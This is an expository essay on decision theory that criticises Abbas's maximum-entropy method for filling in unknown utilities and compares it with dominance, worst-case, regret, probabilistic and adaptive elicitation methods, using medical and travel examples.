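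The patient could take the same test. Suppose she can't choose between her present state and an operation with a 70% chance of a cure. She clearly prefers a 71% chance to a 70% chance, but she still can't choose when the chance is raised to 71%. So 70% can't be the figure at which she is indifferent. If the same is true of every figure from 65% to 80%, none of them can be her answer to the standard gamble.

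The test isn't conclusive, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that there is always a fact about whether one of two options is better or they are equally good, even when nobody can find out which. On this view the patient has an exact figure but doesn't know it, so premise 1 still holds. Others hold that the answer is indeterminate because preference is vague, that some options can't be compared, or that they can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. All three views count against premise 1.

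The view that makes the premise true gives Abbas little support. If the patient can't find her own figure by thinking about it, an adviser who knows only her ranking is unlikely to have found it by making the steps between utilities equal.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff have argued that people often work out their preferences only when asked, and that the way of asking affects the result. An experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971 supports this. They showed people pairs of bets with almost the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

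The participants first chose one bet from each pair. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of the 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Someone who does this seems to value the safer bet more when choosing and the riskier one more when setting a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

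A common explanation is that people who set a price on a gamble start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of winning it. When they choose between gambles, they pay more attention to the chances. If so, people form each answer in response to the question, and neither answer reveals a utility function that existed beforehand.

The patient's figure might likewise depend on whether her doctors ask her to choose between options or to name an acceptable risk. But hardly anyone in her position would rank death above a cure, however the doctors asked. Fischhoff suggested that people may have firm basic values but still have to work out what those values imply for an unfamiliar question. The patient's ranking could therefore be a firm preference even if she has no exact figure for the risk she would accept.

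If people form preferences in this way, asking the patient isn't a simple measurement either. But she forms the preference herself when her doctors ask, and can consider her own reasons, whereas she has no part in it when an adviser assigns 0.5.

### Mental states or summaries of preference

Whether the patient has a utility that nobody has measured also depends on what utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts psychological realism, the view that utilities measure something real such as strength of desire, with formalism, the view that they are only a convenient way to represent preferences. If formalism is right, a patient with no settled preferences about risky operations has no exact utility for her present state. If realism is right, she might want things to a definite degree even if she has never compared them with a gamble.

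The utilities that fit a person's choices might not match her desires. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't human. Likewise, a theorem may show that someone's preferences fit a utility function without showing that the function describes her state of mind. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his old preferences. Because the theorem derives utilities from preferences, it still gives him the same ones, although he now wants different things.

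Meacham and Weisberg add that real people often don't maximize expected utility. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Someone could save the theory by supposing that bargains give these shoppers a special pleasure. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it becomes just the part of a preference that beliefs don't explain, which is much less interesting.

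This matters for the patient even if her desires fit the equal steps. Suppose she prefers the cure to her present state exactly as strongly as she prefers her present state to death, so 0.5 is correct in that sense. She may still refuse the operation because she can't accept a 40% risk of dying. An adviser can infer her choice from the strength of her desires only by assuming that she decides by expected utility.

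Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that it is preferable to treat utilities as psychologically real when describing people, but that theorists can't dispense with the view that utilities merely represent preferences when saying what people ought to do. Abbas's method can be used for both purposes. A firm might use it to predict a rival's bids, and an adviser might use it to recommend an operation. If utilities only represent preferences in the second case, an adviser who assigns an exact utility to a patient with incomplete preferences is adding preferences that the patient doesn't have.

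The debate isn't settled. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) defends a behavioural interpretation of preference even for people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. On that interpretation, a utility of 0.5 is correct if the patient is disposed to accept operations with more than a 50% chance of a cure and refuse the rest. On a realist interpretation, it is correct if her desires have the right strengths. The even spacing of the assigned utilities isn't evidence that either condition holds.

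### What an exact number assumes

According to premise 4, the maximum-entropy function assumes no preferences without evidence. Abbas argues that unequal steps would imply something about the person beyond the ranking. But equal steps imply that the cure is exactly as far above the patient's present state as that state is above death, which her ranking doesn't support either.

Her ranking doesn't show how high the chance of a cure must be for her to accept an operation. If the adviser assigns a utility of 0.5, she should accept when the chance is above 50% and refuse when it is below. A utility of 0.9 would move that threshold to 90%. Treating the two steps alike may make 0.5 a better guess than 0.9, but with either number the adviser attributes a complete set of preferences to her. If the adviser thinks all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, there is only a 10% chance that her utility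 is between 0.45 and 0.55.

A weaker premise would be that assigning 0.5 means assuming less about her than assigning any other exact number. To defend it, Abbas would need a measure of how much one assumes in choosing a utility function, but entropy measures only how even the steps in utility are.

Premise 3 is more plausible, but it doesn't favour an exact number either. It requires the adviser to assume neither that the patient would accept the operation nor that she would refuse it. An adviser who followed this rule strictly would keep the whole compatible set.

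The same problem arises for probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows a lot about both players and knows they are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows that one player is much better but not which one. She should give each player an even chance in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first.

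One patient may think carefully and conclude that her present state is worth 0.5 to her, while another has only ranked the outcomes. The method gives both the same utility function, with 0.5 for the present state. An operation with a 60% chance of a cure is right for the first patient if her answer is accurate. For the second, an adviser who thinks all values are equally likely should think there is a 40% chance that the operation is wrong. The adviser can't tell this difference from the assigned utility alone.

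### The adviser's ignorance and the patient's preferences

Even if all four premises were true, it wouldn't follow that the assigned function describes what the patient wants, because the function depends partly on the adviser's ignorance of the patient's preferences.

Suppose a nurse once heard a patient refuse an operation with an 80% chance of a cure, and the patient's surgeon doesn't know this. By Abbas's method, the nurse should assign the patient's present state a utility of 0.8, and the surgeon should assign it 0.5. Both have applied the method correctly, but at most one of these numbers can be the patient's own utility.

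Patients with different preferences can also get the same number. Abbas requires an adviser to assign the same utilities to people who rank the outcomes in the same order, if the adviser has the same preference information about them. This is a sensible rule about evidence, because an adviser who knows equally little about two people has no basis for distinguishing them, but their preferences may still differ. One patient may have a stiff knee, while another has been in severe pain for months. If both rank cure, present state and death in that order, the adviser assigns 0.5 to each patient's present state and recommends that the patient with the stiff knee take a 40% risk of death for a cure.

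Any sensible adviser would know that few people would risk so much to cure a stiff knee. But if knowledge about other people doesn't count as preference information, premise 2 leaves out much of what an adviser knows.

Neslo and Cooke recommend describing a population by a distribution over utility functions, which would show how often advice based on a common number is wrong. Suppose 100 patients give the same ranking, and their utilities for their present states are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, but an adviser who recommends the operation to all 100 goes against the preferences of about 40. If 80 patients instead value their present state above 0.8, the same recommendation is wrong for at least 80.

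The argument is stronger if it concludes only that 0.5 is a good estimate, but then it needs another premise about what makes an estimate good. The averaging derivation provides one. Suppose the adviser treats all values as equally likely. Averaged over all patients, the utility lost by those who would rather refuse the operation is 0.08 if the adviser recommends it, and the utility lost by those who want it is 0.18 if the adviser withholds it. This is a reason to recommend the operation, but it comes from the probabilities the adviser gives to the patient's possible utilities, not from the entropy of her utility steps.

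### Replies on behalf of the method

A defender of Abbas could say that the adviser has to use some number, because refusing to assign a utility doesn't make the adviser neutral. The surgeon must either operate or not, and not operating treats the patient's present state as worth at least 0.6.

This is right, but the decision requires only a judgment about whether her utility is above or below 0.6, and some decision rules work with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Having to act also doesn't make the assigned number her own. An adviser who tells her family "she values her present state at 0.5" is reporting a preference that nobody has observed. If the adviser says instead that nobody knows how she values it and that 0.5 is a working assumption, relatives who know her well can more easily object.

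Another reply is that the adviser can revise the assignment after learning more. This is a good defence when decisions are small and repeated, because the adviser can learn from the early ones. But the patient can't undo the operation, and she may not survive to correct the adviser's estimate.

The method can also be slow to correct a wrong utility, because an observed choice moves the assigned utility only to the point where the two options tie. Suppose the patient recovers enough to speak, values her present state at 0.95, and refuses the operation. Her assigned utility rises only to 0.6, so the adviser should still recommend an operation with a 61% chance of a cure. If she then refuses one with a 70% chance, her assigned utility rises to 0.7. She would have to keep refusing better operations before the assigned utility came close to her own.

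Finally, the adviser can run a sensitivity check, varying the assigned utility to see whether the recommendation changes. Here it changes at 0.6, which is close to 0.5, so the recommendation is fragile. The adviser needs the assigned number only when functions in the compatible set favour different options, and the number then settles a choice that the patient's known preferences leave open.

When the adviser knows only the patient's ranking, some compatible utility functions favour the operation and others favour refusing it, whatever the chance of a cure. The adviser then has to judge how likely the patient's own function is to reverse the recommendation. If the operation cures 99% of patients and kills the rest, only a patient who values her present state above 0.99 would refuse. If all values are equally likely, the probability that she does is 1%. But most people with a stiff knee might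 refuse, since a 1% risk of death is high for such a minor complaint.

A sensitivity check also shows the adviser what to ask if the patient can answer only one question. The adviser only needs to know whether the patient would accept this operation, not an exact figure. If all values are equally likely, asking her first raises the average expected utility from 0.60 to 0.68, the same gain as raising the operation's chance of a cure from 60% to 68%.

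## Deciding without a single filled-in utility function

An adviser can recommend an option without first filling in the missing utilities. Some methods use the whole set of utility functions compatible with the person's known preferences, some put probabilities on that set, and others narrow it by asking the person another question. These methods can lead to different recommendations from maximum-entropy utility, and from one another, even about a single ticket.

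### One ticket, six methods

The traveller still holds her Bangkok ticket, and her friend still offers a 60% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. She once kept such a ticket rather than take an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, so Bangkok's utility is at least 0.5. Suppose she also once gave up a Bangkok ticket for a 90% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, so its utility is at most 0.9. The friend's offer has a utility of 0.6 wherever Bangkok's utility falls in that range.

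| Method | What the adviser compares | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.6 with every value from 0.5 to 0.9 | None |
| Maximum entropy | 0.6 with the value that makes the steps most even, 0.5 | Swap |
| Average, with all values equally likely | 0.6 with 0.7 | Keep |
| Best worst case | 0.6 with the lowest possible value, 0.5 | Swap |
| Smallest possible regret | A loss of up to 0.1 from keeping with a loss of up to 0.3 from swapping | Keep |
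| One more question | Whether Bangkok's utility is above 0.6 | Keep if it is, swap if not |

Regret is the utility she loses by not choosing the better option. If she keeps the ticket and Bangkok's utility is 0.5, she loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If she swaps it and Bangkok's utility is 0.9, she loses 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The maximum-entropy and worst-case methods agree here partly by luck. Maximum entropy picks the possible value nearest to 0.5, while the worst case for a ticket holder is always the lowest. Suppose the range were 0.1 to 0.5 and the friend offered a 30% chance of Cardiff. Under maximum entropy, Bangkok would still be worth 0.5 and she should keep the ticket, but under the worst-case method it would be worth 0.1 and she should swap.

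The average and the regret rule agree when only one utility is missing and the alternative is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, because both then compare the chance of the best outcome with the midpoint of the missing utility's possible range.

### Dominance and potential optimality

One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every utility function in the compatible set, and better under some. To check this, the adviser finds the lowest and highest possible difference in expected utility between the two options. Expected utility is linear in the utility steps, so the adviser can find both values by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. For the traveller, the ticket's expected utility minus the offer's ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so neither dominates.

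*Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* adds two checks. The adviser can test whether the person's statements are consistent, meaning at least one utility function fits them all. The adviser can also test whether an option is potentially optimal, meaning it is best under at least one of those functions.

Potential optimality can rule out options that dominance leaves in. Suppose a second friend offers the traveller a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 28% chance of Cardiff and a 22% chance of Amsterdam. If Bangkok's utility is u, this lottery is worth 0.28 + 0.5u. It beats the ticket when u is below 0.56 and beats the first friend's offer when u is above 0.64, so neither option dominates it. But it is never the best of the three, because a coin toss between keeping the ticket and taking the first offer is worth 0.30 + 0.5u, which is always higher.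 The adviser can therefore drop the second friend's lottery without knowing u.

The paper applies these checks to outcomes with several attributes, where the adviser may not know how much weight each attribute deserves. Its example is a well-known study of nuclear siting. *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information* also allows for doubt about the probabilities. The decision maker can give limits for the probabilities and for the sure amount that is as good as a simple lottery, and can state some strict preferences between options.

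Dominance assumes that the person maximizes expected utility and has answered correctly. It doesn't require guessing where in the compatible set her utilities lie, but as a result it often yields no advice. It never conflicts with maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy function is in the compatible set, so an option that is strictly better under every function in the set is also better under that one.

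### The best worst case

Preference-robust optimization always gives an answer. The adviser works out the lowest expected utility that each option could have, given what is known of the person's preferences, and recommends the option for which this figure is highest:

max over z of [ min over u in the compatible set of E[u(f(z, ξ))] ].

Here z is the decision, ξ stands for the uncertain events, and f(z, ξ) is the resulting payoff. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* gives practical ways to solve such problems when the adviser knows some of the person's choices between lotteries and perhaps the general shape of her utility function (for example, that she is risk averse).

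Like Abbas, Hu and Mehrotra treat the utility function as a cumulative probability distribution. They describe what the adviser knows by constraints on the distribution's moments and solve the problem by linear programming, according to Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*. But they use the analogy to find the least favourable function for each decision, so they don't need to argue that any particular function is neutral.

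The method is too cautious when the compatible set is large. Its recommendation can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Rescaling one utility function never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility, but the worst-case rule compares levels of utility across different functions. Suppose the adviser keeps Amsterdam at 0 but sets Bangkok, instead of Cardiff, to 1. The ticket is then worth 1 under every function, while the friend's offer is worth between 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The offer's worst case is now below the ticket's, so the adviser should recommend keeping the ticket.

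The problem resembles comparing utilities between people, because each function in the set describes a different person the traveller might be. Rules based on averages or regret also depend on the choice of scale. If the friend offered a 69% chance of Cardiff, both rules would favour the ticket on the original scale and the offer on the new one.

For money, the adviser can avoid the problem by comparing certainty equivalents, which are in dollars whatever the utility scale. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* also includes this version, which can lead to different advice. Suppose a client can have $50 for sure or a 60% chance of $100, and the utility of $50 lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst-case utility is 0.5 for the $50 and 0.6 for the gamble, so the adviser would recommend the gamble. In dollars, the sure amount is worth $50 under every utility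 function, but the gamble is worth less than $50 if the utility of $50 is above 0.6, so the adviser would recommend the sure amount.

### Making the worst case less extreme

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, tried to reduce this caution. Like Abbas, they describe a utility function by its steps, and each choice the person makes cuts away part of the simplex. Their estimate is the analytic centre of what is left, the point that maximizes the product of the steps and of the margins by which each observed choice holds.

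With only a ranking, this gives equal steps, as maximum entropy does. For the traveller, whose two choices put Bangkok's utility u between 0.5 and 0.9, the analytic centre maximizes

u × (1 − u) × (u − 0.5) × (0.9 − u),

which gives u ≈ 0.67. She should therefore keep the ticket. Unlike maximum entropy, the analytic centre never turns an observed choice into a tie, because the product would then be zero. But it counts repeated evidence twice. If the traveller turns down the even chance of Cardiff a second time, the factor (u − 0.5) appears twice and the estimate rises to 0.74, although her second choice rules out nothing new.

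Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated person whose utility function they knew. After each answer, they measured how far the central estimate was from the true utilities and how wide the range of possible utilities remained.

| Questions asked | Largest error in the central estimate | Widest remaining range for a single utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
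| 50 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

After ten questions, at least one amount of money could still have had almost any utility from 0 to 1, even though the central estimate was never off by more than 0.19. A worst-case adviser would have had to plan for those extremes. This example covers only one simulated person, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but it shows why worst-case advice can improve slowly even as the central estimate becomes fairly accurate.

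To make the advice less cautious, Zhang and colleagues allow the utility steps to move only part of the way from the analytic centre towards their limits. The adviser chooses how far, and that choice can change the recommendation. For the traveller, Bangkok's utility in the full worst case is 0.5, which favours the friend's offer. If the adviser lets it fall less than about 40% of the way from 0.67 to 0.5, it stays above 0.6, which favours the ticket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller set may leave out the person's true utility function.

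### A probability distribution over utility functions

The adviser can instead ask how likely each utility function is. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) does this for prenatal testing. The tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality but raised the risk of miscarriage, and women differed in how bad they considered each outcome. Doctors often used one set of utilities for everyone, and so recommended testing for all women over 35.

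Chajewska and colleagues started from a distribution estimated from other women's utilities and updated it after each answer. They chose between strategies using the average utility of each outcome. They asked questions until the expected loss from stopping fell below a chosen threshold. This loss is the average amount by which the best strategy for the woman would beat the recommended one.

If all values from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally likely, the traveller's expected loss is 0.0125 if she keeps the ticket and 0.1125 if she swaps it. An adviser willing to accept an expected loss of 0.02 would recommend keeping the ticket without asking her anything more.

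The data came from 51 pregnant women who had answered detailed questions for an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every woman had been in a test group. The decision model had 108 outcomes, but few questions were needed. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages.

| Stopping rule | Average number of questions | Average utility lost | Largest loss |
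|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3 to 3.9 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9 to 9.0 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

These results are encouraging because the women's utilities came from real interviews, not from a formula. Still, some errors were serious despite the low averages. Under the looser rule, one recommendation led to a utility loss of 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The database was too small to estimate how a woman's utilities for different outcomes are related, so the tests treated them as independent.

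This approach can use knowledge about other people, such as the fact that hardly anyone would risk death to cure a stiff knee. But it needs data on suitable people. Without such data, the adviser must choose a distribution, which raises the problem of a neutral starting point again. Suppose records of similar travellers suggest an 80% chance that Bangkok's utility is between 0.5 and 0.6, and a 20% chance that it is between 0.6 and 0.9, with the values in each range equally likely. The average is 0.59 instead of 0.7, so the traveller should swap.

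The approach gives the same result as maximum entropy when only the ranking is known and every utility function compatible with it is equally likely, but the two can lead to different decisions once the person has revealed some choices.

### Sampling the compatible set

With many outcomes, the adviser can estimate these averages from a random sample of compatible utility functions. The sample also shows how firm the advice is. In the traveller's case, the ticket would have the higher expected utility under about 75% of the sampled functions.

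Drawing functions at random and discarding the incompatible ones becomes wasteful as answers accumulate. If each of 20 answers rules out half of the remaining functions, only about one draw in a million is kept. More careful sampling methods can reduce the waste, but the adviser still has to choose a distribution to draw from.

When the data describe a group, the adviser can change the weights of the sampled functions instead of discarding any. Neslo and Cooke illustrate this with ten imaginary people who choose among three alternatives and each start with a weight of 0.1. Two of them choose the first alternative, but half the real group does, so each of those two gets a weight of 0.25. Five choose the third alternative, compared with a fifth of the real group, so each of those five gets a weight of 0.04. Adjusting the weights to match a second set of choices partly undoes the first adjustments.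 After 17 rounds, the weighted sample matches both sets of real choices.

This produces a distribution for the group rather than one person's utilities, but an adviser could use it as a starting point for a new client. Neslo and Cooke split their 17 health states into five overlapping sets of five, so that nobody had to rank all 17 at once. Some pairs appeared in two sets, which let the researchers spot people who ranked the same pair in opposite orders.

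### Choosing the next question

Asking another question is often better than arguing over which rule to use. In *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation* (2004), Abbas chooses the yes-or-no question expected to reduce entropy the most. Entropy here measures the observer's uncertainty about the utilities, whereas in *Maximum Entropy Utility* it measures how evenly a single utility function is spread over its steps.

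If all values from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally likely, the most informative question is whether the traveller would give up her ticket for a 70% chance of Cardiff. She is equally likely to say yes or no, so her answer gives one bit of information. Asking about a 60% chance gives only 0.81 bits on average, because the adviser already thinks she is 75% likely to refuse.

If the 70% question is the only one asked, though, it doesn't help her decide about her friend's offer. If she would refuse a 70% chance, Bangkok's utility is above 0.7 and she should keep the ticket, as the adviser was already going to recommend. If she would accept, its utility is between 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.6. That ties with the friend's offer, so she gains nothing by changing plan.

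| Question | Average information | Average gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Would she swap for a 70% chance of Cardiff? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Would she swap for a 60% chance of Cardiff? | 0.81 bits | 0.0125 |

Chajewska and colleagues choose questions by the gain in expected utility, known as the value of information. They proved that, when utilities are independent, the best question about an outcome always concerns a value at which two strategies tie (0.6 in this example). The adviser has to consider only those values, which makes the search much shorter. But the researchers look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

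Reducing entropy makes more sense if the adviser expects to help the traveller with many different decisions, while the value of information is the better guide for a single decision. Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen (2016), in *Entropy-optimal weight constraint elicitation with additive multi-attribute utility models*, combine the two concerns. They choose comparisons between options with several attributes by the expected gain in information, but also estimate when further answers are unlikely to make the decision clearer. They can keep the comparisons simple by limiting how many attributes differ between the two options.

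Chen, Liu and Xu's method doesn't need probabilities over utility functions. They find the amount of money whose utility has the widest remaining range, then ask a question that cuts this range in half. For the traveller, that is again the 70% question. They prove that under certain conditions the compatible set shrinks to the person's true utility function as the number of questions grows. In their simulations, it shrank much faster than under several earlier methods. The main version of their method assumes the person is risk averse and the adviser knows an upper limit on how steeply her utility can rise. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs neither assumption, but Chen and colleagues say that polyhedral methods like it don't guarantee that the set will shrink to the true utility function.

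### When people answer inconsistently

Most of these methods treat every answer as correct, so a single slip can remove the person's true utility function from the compatible set for good. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people make the same choice only about 75–85% of the time when a risky choice is repeated. They therefore add a random error to each option's expected utility. The probability that a person chooses option X over option Y is then

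1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)])/σ)),

where a larger σ means less reliable answers. If Bangkok's utility is 0.7 and σ is 0.07, the traveller will turn down the 60% offer about 81% of the time. Chen and Liu choose the risk-averse utility function, and the σ, that make the observed answers most likely. An odd answer then counts as weak evidence instead of ruling anything out.

Possible errors also make the answer to the decisive question less conclusive. Suppose any answer has a 20% chance of being a slip, and the traveller says that she would take the 60% offer. If all values from 0.5 to 0.9 were equally likely beforehand, Bangkok's average utility falls from 0.70 to 0.64, which still favours the ticket. If she gives the same answer again, and slips are independent, it falls to 0.58, which favours the offer. It would be strange to overrule her after one answer about the offer in front of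 her, so the adviser should ask again.

Questions far from the person's point of indifference are easier to answer reliably. In Chajewska and colleagues' tests, the first question was on average 0.41 from the woman's indifference point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. By contrast, the standard gamble leads people towards their indifference point, where their answers are least reliable.

In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues tested short adaptive questionnaires on 71 paid participants in Paris. They measured how people weight probabilities, not their utilities, but the procedure is similar, with each answer tightening an upper and a lower limit on an unknown curve. They suggest detecting slips by adding a few questions at those limits, where the earlier answers, if correct, predict the reply. An adviser could also run the procedure twice, which Bertani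 and colleagues say would take 21 questions on average, compared with 25 for a standard method that repeatedly halves the range.

Someone who makes Allais's choices and stands by them isn't choosing that way by mistake, so expected utility describes that person poorly even with random error added. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend worst-case decisions to cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to treat gains and losses differently and to overweight or underweight some probabilities. The adviser then has to learn up to three functions instead of one, which requires more questions and more kinds of questions. Their tests use simulated answers, so they don't show how well real people would cope with the questionnaire.

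### Which method works best

Nobody seems to have compared maximum-entropy utility with these alternatives on the same decisions. Most existing comparisons are between ways of choosing questions, and most use simulated people.

The traveller's case shows why simulations alone can't establish which method is better. If her utility for Bangkok is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, she loses an average of 0.1125 in utility by following maximum entropy and 0.0125 by following the averaging method. But this test draws her utility from the same distribution that the averaging method assumes. If the simulated travellers all have utilities between 0.5 and 0.6, maximum entropy leads every one of them to the right choice, while averaging over the wider range leads them all to the wrong one.

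A fairer test would start with fully measured utility functions, such as those of the 51 women in the prenatal study. Researchers could hide most of each woman's answers, apply each method to the same few remaining answers, and use her full utility function to calculate how much utility she would lose by following each recommendation.
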